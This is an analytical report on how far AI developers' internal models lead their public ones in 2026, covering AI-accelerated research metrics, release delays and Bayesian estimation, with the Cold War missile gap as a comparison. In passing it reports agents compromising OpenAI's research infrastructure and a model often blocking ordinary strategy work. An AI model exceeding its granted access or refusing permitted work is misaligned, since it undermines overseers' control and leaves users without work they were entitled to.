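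Permanently withholding a model doesn't necessarily widen the gap. Anthropic never sold Model 2, but within weeks customers could use Fable 5.1, which scored higher on AECI. The gap can also grow at a company that releases every model it builds, if its models start improving faster while the delay before release stays the same.

### How much AI speeds up research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) measures how much work the company's researchers give to AI agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.

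Running time and spending are inputs, and an agent can run all day without achieving anything. OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

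OpenAI's 18 November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so this isn't a success rate for research as a whole. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. Slow steps limit the overall gain. If agents did half of a project instantly and couldn't help with the other half, the project would go only twice as fast.

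According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. To measure this share, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

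Claude therefore both does the work and serves as the judge in this measurement. A 26% share of the work also doesn't necessarily produce 26% of the progress, because the remaining tasks may include the most important decisions. The rise since February is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

Code volume is a rough measure of researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated in July that researchers were therefore more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one standard economic model, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding would produce √8, or 2.8, times as much research. This figure would be too high if agents write longer code than people do for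 the same task.

### One laboratory's speed-up

METR's October assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring how fast the models themselves improve. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

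The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used these figures to isolate AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. A simple calculation gives the same answer:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With the 80% share unchanged, AI's contribution would range from 1.24 to 2.6. The estimate surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

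Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Most of the evidence covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work could be slower.

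Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive researchers must be for progress to double. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, their pace must more than double to double the total. For example, if methods contributed 0.6 of the old pace and larger training runs 0.4, methods would now have to contribute 1.6, about 2.7 times as much. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.

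Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra's model weights the two equally, so if computing power stays fixed, researchers' output must rise by the square of the speed-up. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times the output. Keeping up that pace takes still more output as researchers use up the easy ideas, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

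Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, but the match offers limited reassurance. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR warned that earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The staff's figure also doesn't isolate the benefit of having a private model. If a public model gave them a gain of 9 times, the internal one would add only a third to that.

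Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. Its August risk report put the gain from AI at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version said the true figure might already be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

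In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that an analyst looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that the unreleased models rule this out. If internal scores start rising faster and public scores don't, the gap between them must be growing, at least for a while.

But faster progress can have other causes. Epoch AI links the public frontier's speed-up in 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably also influenced Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. OpenAI's figures on running time and completed tasks measure research activity, not how fast its models improve. There is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up model progress at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence for other companies.

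### Whether developers gain by holding models back

Releasing a model lets competitors automate their own research with it or train on its outputs, which shrinks the leader's advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from late June 2026, calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release. The downside should grow as AI becomes more useful for research.

The post nevertheless argues for release, on the grounds that a company uses each internal model to build the next one, so a model with bad goals could do its damage long before any public launch. Tests that only delay the launch would come too late to prevent this, and the delay would leave outsiders less time to understand and respond to what was coming. The post recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. This advice is about what would be safest for everyone, and a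 company that cares mainly about its lead might reach the opposite conclusion.

Developers can also restrict what rivals do with a released model, as Anthropic did by limiting Fable 5's answers about building advanced AI. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the same period, lists safeguards, prices and usage limits as ways for insiders to stay ahead even when the public has the same model. Its author did not expect safeguards to matter much. Several commenters disagreed, including one who reported that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 had seriously hindered safety research. Another said Fable often blocked ordinary work on strategy documents.

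A public benchmark score can miss a gap caused by refusals. Staff and customers may have models with identical weights, but a customer gets no benefit when the model refuses their request.

### Delays by governments and developers

Government pressure was a new cause of delay in 2026. By late June, the United States had placed export controls on Claude Fable and kept GPT-5.6 from public release. *Model access for third-parties* predicted that officials would keep making releases harder because of security and international competition. It also forecast longer release lags, partly because governments move slowly and stronger models need more checks.

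These restrictions didn't last long enough to establish a trend. By September, customers could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Existing laws still give companies a reason to keep models in-house, since doing so lets them avoid the laws' public reporting duties.

OpenAI delayed training as well. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it put further restrictions on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

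The August restrictions had little effect on total research. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Restrictions on one model can therefore delay it without slowing the company's research much.

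Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, which affected models it had not yet released. Its later decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks instead holds back the next internal model, while customers can still get existing ones. If all internal progress stopped for six weeks and public scores kept rising by 2 points a month, the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models would shrink by almost 3 points. The real effect should be smaller, since reinforcement learning can continue on models that have finished pretraining.

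Calls for a slowdown would also affect the gap in different ways. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had urged companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki later proposed limits on pretraining loss, which would apply even to models a company never released. Dean and Larsen would go further by moving computing power from research to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51% in their example. Both proposals would restrain internal models, whereas a rule that applies only at release would widen the gap.

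### Why the same delay can hide more

At the rates of progress METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lag between internal and public models would mean a gap of about 3.8 AECI points before October 2025 and 7.3 afterwards. The gap could therefore roughly double even if Anthropic held its models back no longer than before.

The effect on research could be much larger. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The table gives the speed-up in software research from the newest internal model and from older ones.

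| Date in the forecast | Newest internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | About 2× | About 1.5× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

With a constant three-month lag, insiders' advantage over outsiders grows from 1.4 times to 9 times and then 20 times. According to the post, the table overstates the difference for outsiders whose work benefits less from AI than software research does. The dates are also outdated, because the forecasters now expect such models sooner.

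This result holds only if the speed-up from AI doubles faster and faster. If it always took six months to double, the newest model would always provide 1.4 times the speed-up of a model three months old. At a doubling time of three months the ratio would be 2, and at one month it would be 8. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

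### Competition, revenue and Opus 4.7

Developers need revenue from customers to fund their research. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. A company that stopped releasing better models would struggle to keep growing this fast. Open models trailed public closed ones by only four to seven months in early 2026, so within a year its customers could probably download an equally good model for free.

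Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* raised the revenue objection too. One reply was that a company could keep its largest model private and sell smaller ones trained on its outputs, and that these smaller models would still get better and cheaper. The post's author suggested that existing models could earn more as businesses learned to use them, and that investors could see private demonstrations. These replies are plausible for a year or so, but less convincing if a rival releases its best model and takes the customers.

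The release record of 2026 fits the competitive story fairly well. Anthropic released public models about every five weeks from February to September, and Fable gained 9.5 AECI points in two minor versions. Frequent small releases keep customers from falling far behind, even if they never get the newest internal model.

Past claims that labs kept models private for long periods also deserve some scepticism. Amodei's remark about the age of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was vague, and the breakthrough rumoured at OpenAI in January 2025 was apparently just o3.

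Opus 4.7 looks like evidence against the whole argument. It came out 51 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, yet it scored close to the old trend. If Mythos had greatly accelerated research, one might expect the next model to score above that trend.

But the test could have detected only a large speedup. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would gain 1.9 points in those 51 days. Doubling the pace would add another 1.9 points, and increasing it 1.2 times, the AI Futures Project's figure for May, would add only 0.4. Opus 4.7's result was within the margin of error of the old trend, and much of its training may have taken place before staff had Mythos. The result shows that Mythos didn't transform Anthropic's research within seven weeks, but few people had claimed that it did.

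### What the evidence supports for each developer

The capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models grew in the autumn of 2026, but it had been as large before. It was about 8 AECI points just before the Mythos announcement in April, 1.5 in mid-July, and 1.2 around the end of August, after Fable 5.1 went on sale. It then rose to 4.4 in September and 6.9 by early December. These figures don't establish a long-term trend, because the April figure uses an older version of the index and one release could bring the gap back down.

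Large gaps also existed before AI research agents. In early 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally while the public had GPT-3.5. If the internal version was as good as the one later released, the gap was about 7 ECI points, or roughly a year of progress at the pace of the time.

| Developer | Longer lag? | Larger capability gap? | Decision never to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No clear trend; customers waited 3 to 4 months for the level of Mythos Preview, about 1 month for the August model and more than 2 months for the September model | Yes since August, though not clearly above April's level | For some models, including Model 2 |
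| OpenAI | Probably not; 6 months for GPT-4, and at least 1 month for Astra | Unknown; it has published one loss figure and no capability score for its November model | None announced |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Too few dates to tell | Unknown | None announced |

OpenAI hasn't said when its staff first used Astra, so the lag for that model could be much longer than the minimum. The company's new safety requirements may lengthen future lags.

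The case that developers will permanently stop releasing their strongest models rests mostly on forecasts. In June, *Model access for third-parties* gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since sold stronger ones. But the paper gave better-than-even odds that developers would not widely release AI able to outperform human AI researchers until they had superintelligence. That forecast may be tested soon, since Lifland and colleagues now expect such AI in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Some employees at both companies already want to keep future frontier models in-house, but neither company has adopted this as a policy.

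## Combining the signals into one estimate

No single signal settles how far a rival's internal models are ahead of its public ones, so an analyst has to combine several. To do this with Bayes' theorem, the analyst lists the possible leads and multiplies the prior chance of each by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that lead were the true one. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated chances, which add up to 100%.

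### A worked example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. An analyst starts with a 40% chance that a rival's hidden margin is small (under 2 months of progress), a 45% chance that it is medium (2 to 5 months) and a 15% chance that it is large (over 5 months). The rival then announces a result that no public model can match. The analyst thinks a company with a small margin would have had a 10% chance of announcing such a result that month, compared with 30% for a medium margin and 60% for a large one.

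| Hidden margin | Chance before | Chance of the announcement | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 months | 40% | 0.1 | 0.040 | 15% |
| 2 to 5 months | 45% | 0.3 | 0.135 | 51% |
| Over 5 months | 15% | 0.6 | 0.090 | 34% |

The products add up to 0.265, and 0.090 ÷ 0.265 is 34%.

Suppose the analyst's company leads the rival by 3 months in public and has a hidden margin of 2 months. The rival has the better internal model only if its own hidden margin exceeds 5 months, the sum of the two. The announcement raises the chance of that from 15% to 34%, so the analyst's company is still about twice as likely to be ahead in private as behind.

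The 34% estimate depends on guesses. If a company with a large margin had only a 40% chance of making the announcement, the estimate would fall to 26%. The leader's margin matters even more. If it were 1 month instead of 2, the rival would need a margin of only 4 months to count as ahead. If the middle group is spread evenly between 2 and 5 months, a third of it would then qualify, and the estimate would rise to 51%.

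Interpreting the evidence involves guesswork even with better access. METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence than any rival could and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An analyst can at least try a few sets of likelihoods and report the range of resulting estimates.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The next day a newspaper reports the rival's result, with no new information. An analyst who mistakes the story for new evidence and multiplies again by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gets a 55% chance that the margin is over 5 months. The leader now seems more likely to be behind than ahead, and might cancel a planned pause as a result.

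The second multiplication should use the chance of the story given that the announcement has already happened:

P(announcement and story | margin) = P(announcement | margin) × P(story | announcement, margin)

Newspapers would cover a famous result whatever the company's hidden margin was, so the last term is the same for all three groups and the chance stays at 34%.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the reporter also found an employee who uses the model every day. Suppose too that the chance of finding such an employee is 0.5 if the margin is small, 0.6 if it is medium and 0.7 if it is large. The story then raises the chance of a large margin from 34% to 38%.

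Dependence is harder to notice when the signals look different. An anonymous test model, a hidden announcement in an app's code and a hint from an executive may all come from the same product launch. It helps to group signals by the event that produced them, count the most informative one in full, and count each of the others only for what it adds to that one.

Companies can exploit people who don't allow for signals being related. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, model an owner of several news outlets whose readers don't realise that the outlets' stories may be related. The owner can mislead these readers even if they judge each outlet's reliability correctly. A developer could similarly mislead people by repeating one favourable test result in a blog post, an interview and a briefing to investors.

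### When nothing happens

In the worked example, the chance of no announcement was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the margin. If the month had passed without an announcement, the chance of a large margin would have fallen from 15% to 8%.

An analyst who raises the estimate after every announcement but never lowers it after a quiet month will end up too high. Here the analyst started at 15% and saw a 26.5% chance of an announcement. The estimate rises to 34% after an announcement and falls to 8% after a quiet month. Weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, these average 15%, so the expected change in the estimate is zero.

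Many people find it hard to allow for information they haven't seen. In Enke's experiments (*What You See Is All There Is*, 2017), some participants corrected fully for information the setup had withheld from them, but many answered as if it did not exist.

Silence is weaker evidence if the rival may be keeping its results secret. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival would hide all its results. The chances of an announcement then halve to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, and a quiet month lowers the chance of a large margin only to 12%. An announcement would still raise it to 34%, because halving all three chances leaves their ratios unchanged. A second quiet month would also be weaker evidence than the first, because the first would already have made a policy of secrecy more likely.

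### Comparing the signals

In the table, warning time is the time between when outsiders can first see the signal and when the public gets a comparable model. The figures are rough and come from the cases in earlier sections.

| Signal | What it bounds | Typical warning time | How easily a company or hoaxer can fake it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Nothing strictly; they suggest an average margin | 2 to 6 months, if past lags continue | Hard to fake, but a company can split or delay releases | Missing sudden jumps and models that never come out |
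| Anonymous models and leaked names | Minimum ability of a coming product | 1 to 4 weeks | Names are easy to invent; a working model is hard to fake | Naming the wrong maker, or counting variants as generations |
| Announced results | Minimum ability in one field | Days to a year | Hard if a computer can check the result; cost and human help are easy to hide | Treating one expensive success as general ability |
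| Chips and data centres | Maximum training compute | Months, sometimes before training starts | Large sites are hard to hide; their use is easy to hide | Guessing the company's methods wrongly |
| Staff statements | Usually nothing | Days to months | Easy, unless the claim has a date and a test | Reading too much into vague or repeated claims |
| Safety reports and evaluators | Minimum ability on a stated date | From months to none | False scores are risky to publish; omissions are easy | Treating an old or partial list as current and complete |
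| Training curves | Quality after pretraining; the minimum margin if they include capability scores | Unknown, since the newest models are still unreleased | Loss is fairly easy to distort; capability scores less so | Ignoring what the model learned after pretraining |

Evaluators may know about a model long before they can warn the public. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the release on 9 November. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but published this assessment only on release day. Its October report on Anthropic, published four days before the release, covered the same version under the name "Model 3 Early", so the public couldn't tell which model it was.

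The maximum in the row on chips applies only to compute, not to capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new state of the art in August 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, its larger model from earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to better training after pretraining, which OpenAI could scale up more quickly on a smaller model. An analyst who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

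Signals that seem to disagree may be measuring different things. Model 2 barely led on Anthropic's general index, but Mowshowitz presumes that it was several releases ahead for the company's internal work. Averaging the two would give an inaccurate estimate of both. A rival should give more weight to the internal work if it is worried about research speed, and to the general index if it is worried about losing customers.

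### Why estimates err upward

Leaks can get too much weight in an estimate because they are memorable. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* (Maurer, 2007), a set of slides on the CIA veteran Richards Heuer's handbook for intelligence analysts, lists vividness first among the things that distort judgement. Vivid, concrete and personal information influences people more than it should. For example, a researcher's shocked reaction to a new model is easier to remember than six months in which the same company's releases stayed on trend. According to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), people also fail to notice that information is missing and are too confident in their judgements.

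People can mistake a worst-case planning figure for a forecast. If the three groups in the worked example have average margins of 1, 3.5 and 7 months, the expected margin after the announcement is 4.3 months. A security team may sensibly prepare for 7 months, but colleagues may then repeat that figure without explaining that it was a precaution.

Publicity also pushes estimates up, since companies announce successes and seldom mention failures. Outsiders may then assume that every success took enormous resources, as they did when they overestimated the compute behind Claude in 2026. Willison (2025) reproduced an earlier, similar correction, a writer's note that Anthropic had been in touch to say Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

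Overestimating a rival can be dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had rushed because of inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. It adds that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress in AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Those participants really were behind, but a company that wrongly believed it was losing would probably feel the same pressure.

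### Why estimates err downward

An analyst who extends a trend will miss any model that departs from it, as Mythos Preview did. An analyst who treats a company's silence as proof that it has no unreleased model is likely to miss the models that matter most to a rival, because the company has the most reason to keep those secret.

Overestimates and underestimates don't reliably cancel out. An analyst might overrate a company that talks a lot and underrate one that says nothing, and so rank them in the wrong order.

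### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would soon have, and later evidence showed by how much. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the estimates that followed (in CIA 1970). The highest, from December 1957, was that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

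The figure of 500 missiles came mostly from an earlier prediction about bombers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of historical studies published by the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains its origin. The US Air Force had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it thought an attack on the United States would need that many. When the bombers failed to appear, the Air Force applied the same number to missiles.

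Later forecasts fell slowly. The table compares them with the launcher counts that analysts eventually established, 4 in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Main estimate, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
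| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

Satellites did the most to correct the error. The first fully successful flight of the CORONA programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. As coverage grew, many suspected missile sites turned out not to be missile sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and British intelligence, reported in spring 1961 that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, which the State Department later published, cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers.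 It also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true number.

### Why the error lasted

The agencies knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but very little about how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt the threat was too important to leave them out. The Soviet Union had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. Analysts could not learn of that decision by watching successful tests. Similarly, an AI company could prove a famous theorem with a model that is too expensive for its own researchers to use every day.

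The estimators did not treat missing evidence as a reason to lower their numbers. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but it had carried out only 25 by late August. The panel concluded that the programme was not a crash effort, yet still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962. The CIA calculated that a force of 500 might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 possible launch sites without confirming any outside the test range.

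How much a failed search reveals depends on how thorough it was. If photographs cover a share *c* of the places where missiles might be, the chance of missing all of *n* sites is roughly:

P(no site found) = (1 − *c*)^*n*

If coverage were 5%, to take an invented figure, the chance of missing all ten sites would be 60%, so finding none would be weak evidence that they don't exist. With 50% coverage, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, and it had become much harder to argue that the missiles were somewhere else.

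The estimates also relied on boasts. Khrushchev declared in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. Two CIA papers that year treated the claim as fact, though he had strong reason to exaggerate.

American organisations had reasons to exaggerate too. A large Soviet missile force would justify a larger budget for the US Air Force, which gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest, but even these were usually too high. The agencies shared their evidence, so agreement between them was not independent confirmation.

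The forecasts relied on a reasonable-sounding assumption. According to a 1961 document published by the State Department, the June estimate assumed that the Soviet Union had been deploying missiles at a fairly steady pace for several years. Stoertz adds that the estimators meant to adjust their early figures gradually. Adjusting gradually helps estimators avoid overreacting to each new report, but an estimate that starts far from the truth then stays wrong for years.

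The same agencies estimated medium-range missiles much more accurately. Their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers stayed essentially the same after the new evidence arrived. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, made better estimates of ICBMs and worse ones of medium-range missiles. These results don't show that secret programmes are always smaller than they look, or that one group of analysts was simply more cautious.

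### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Missile launchers are large and fixed in place, so satellites can count them. Satellites can also find data centres, but no photograph can show how good a company's best model is, because the same building could hold a breakthrough model, a failed experiment or a service for customers.

But AI companies reveal far more than the Soviet Union did. They sell many of their models, so rivals can test them, and employees of different companies talk to each other and sometimes change employers. Anthropic has published measurements of its internal research and plans to let outside evaluators check them. American analysts in 1959 had no comparable way to verify Khrushchev's claims.

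AI analysts can also check their estimates sooner than analysts who counted missile launchers could. A developer often releases a model as good as its current internal one within months, and an analyst who recorded a dated estimate can then compare it with the released model. But the result also goes out of date faster. A confirmed launcher count stayed useful for months, whereas a developer's hidden margin (its internal model's lead over its public one) can shrink by several points on the day it releases a new model.

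Anthropic's own scores confirm that the AI gap exists, which is its largest difference from the missile gap. The missile gap is a good reason to distrust an estimate built on boasts, shared assumptions and worst cases, but not to set a rival's hidden margin at zero.
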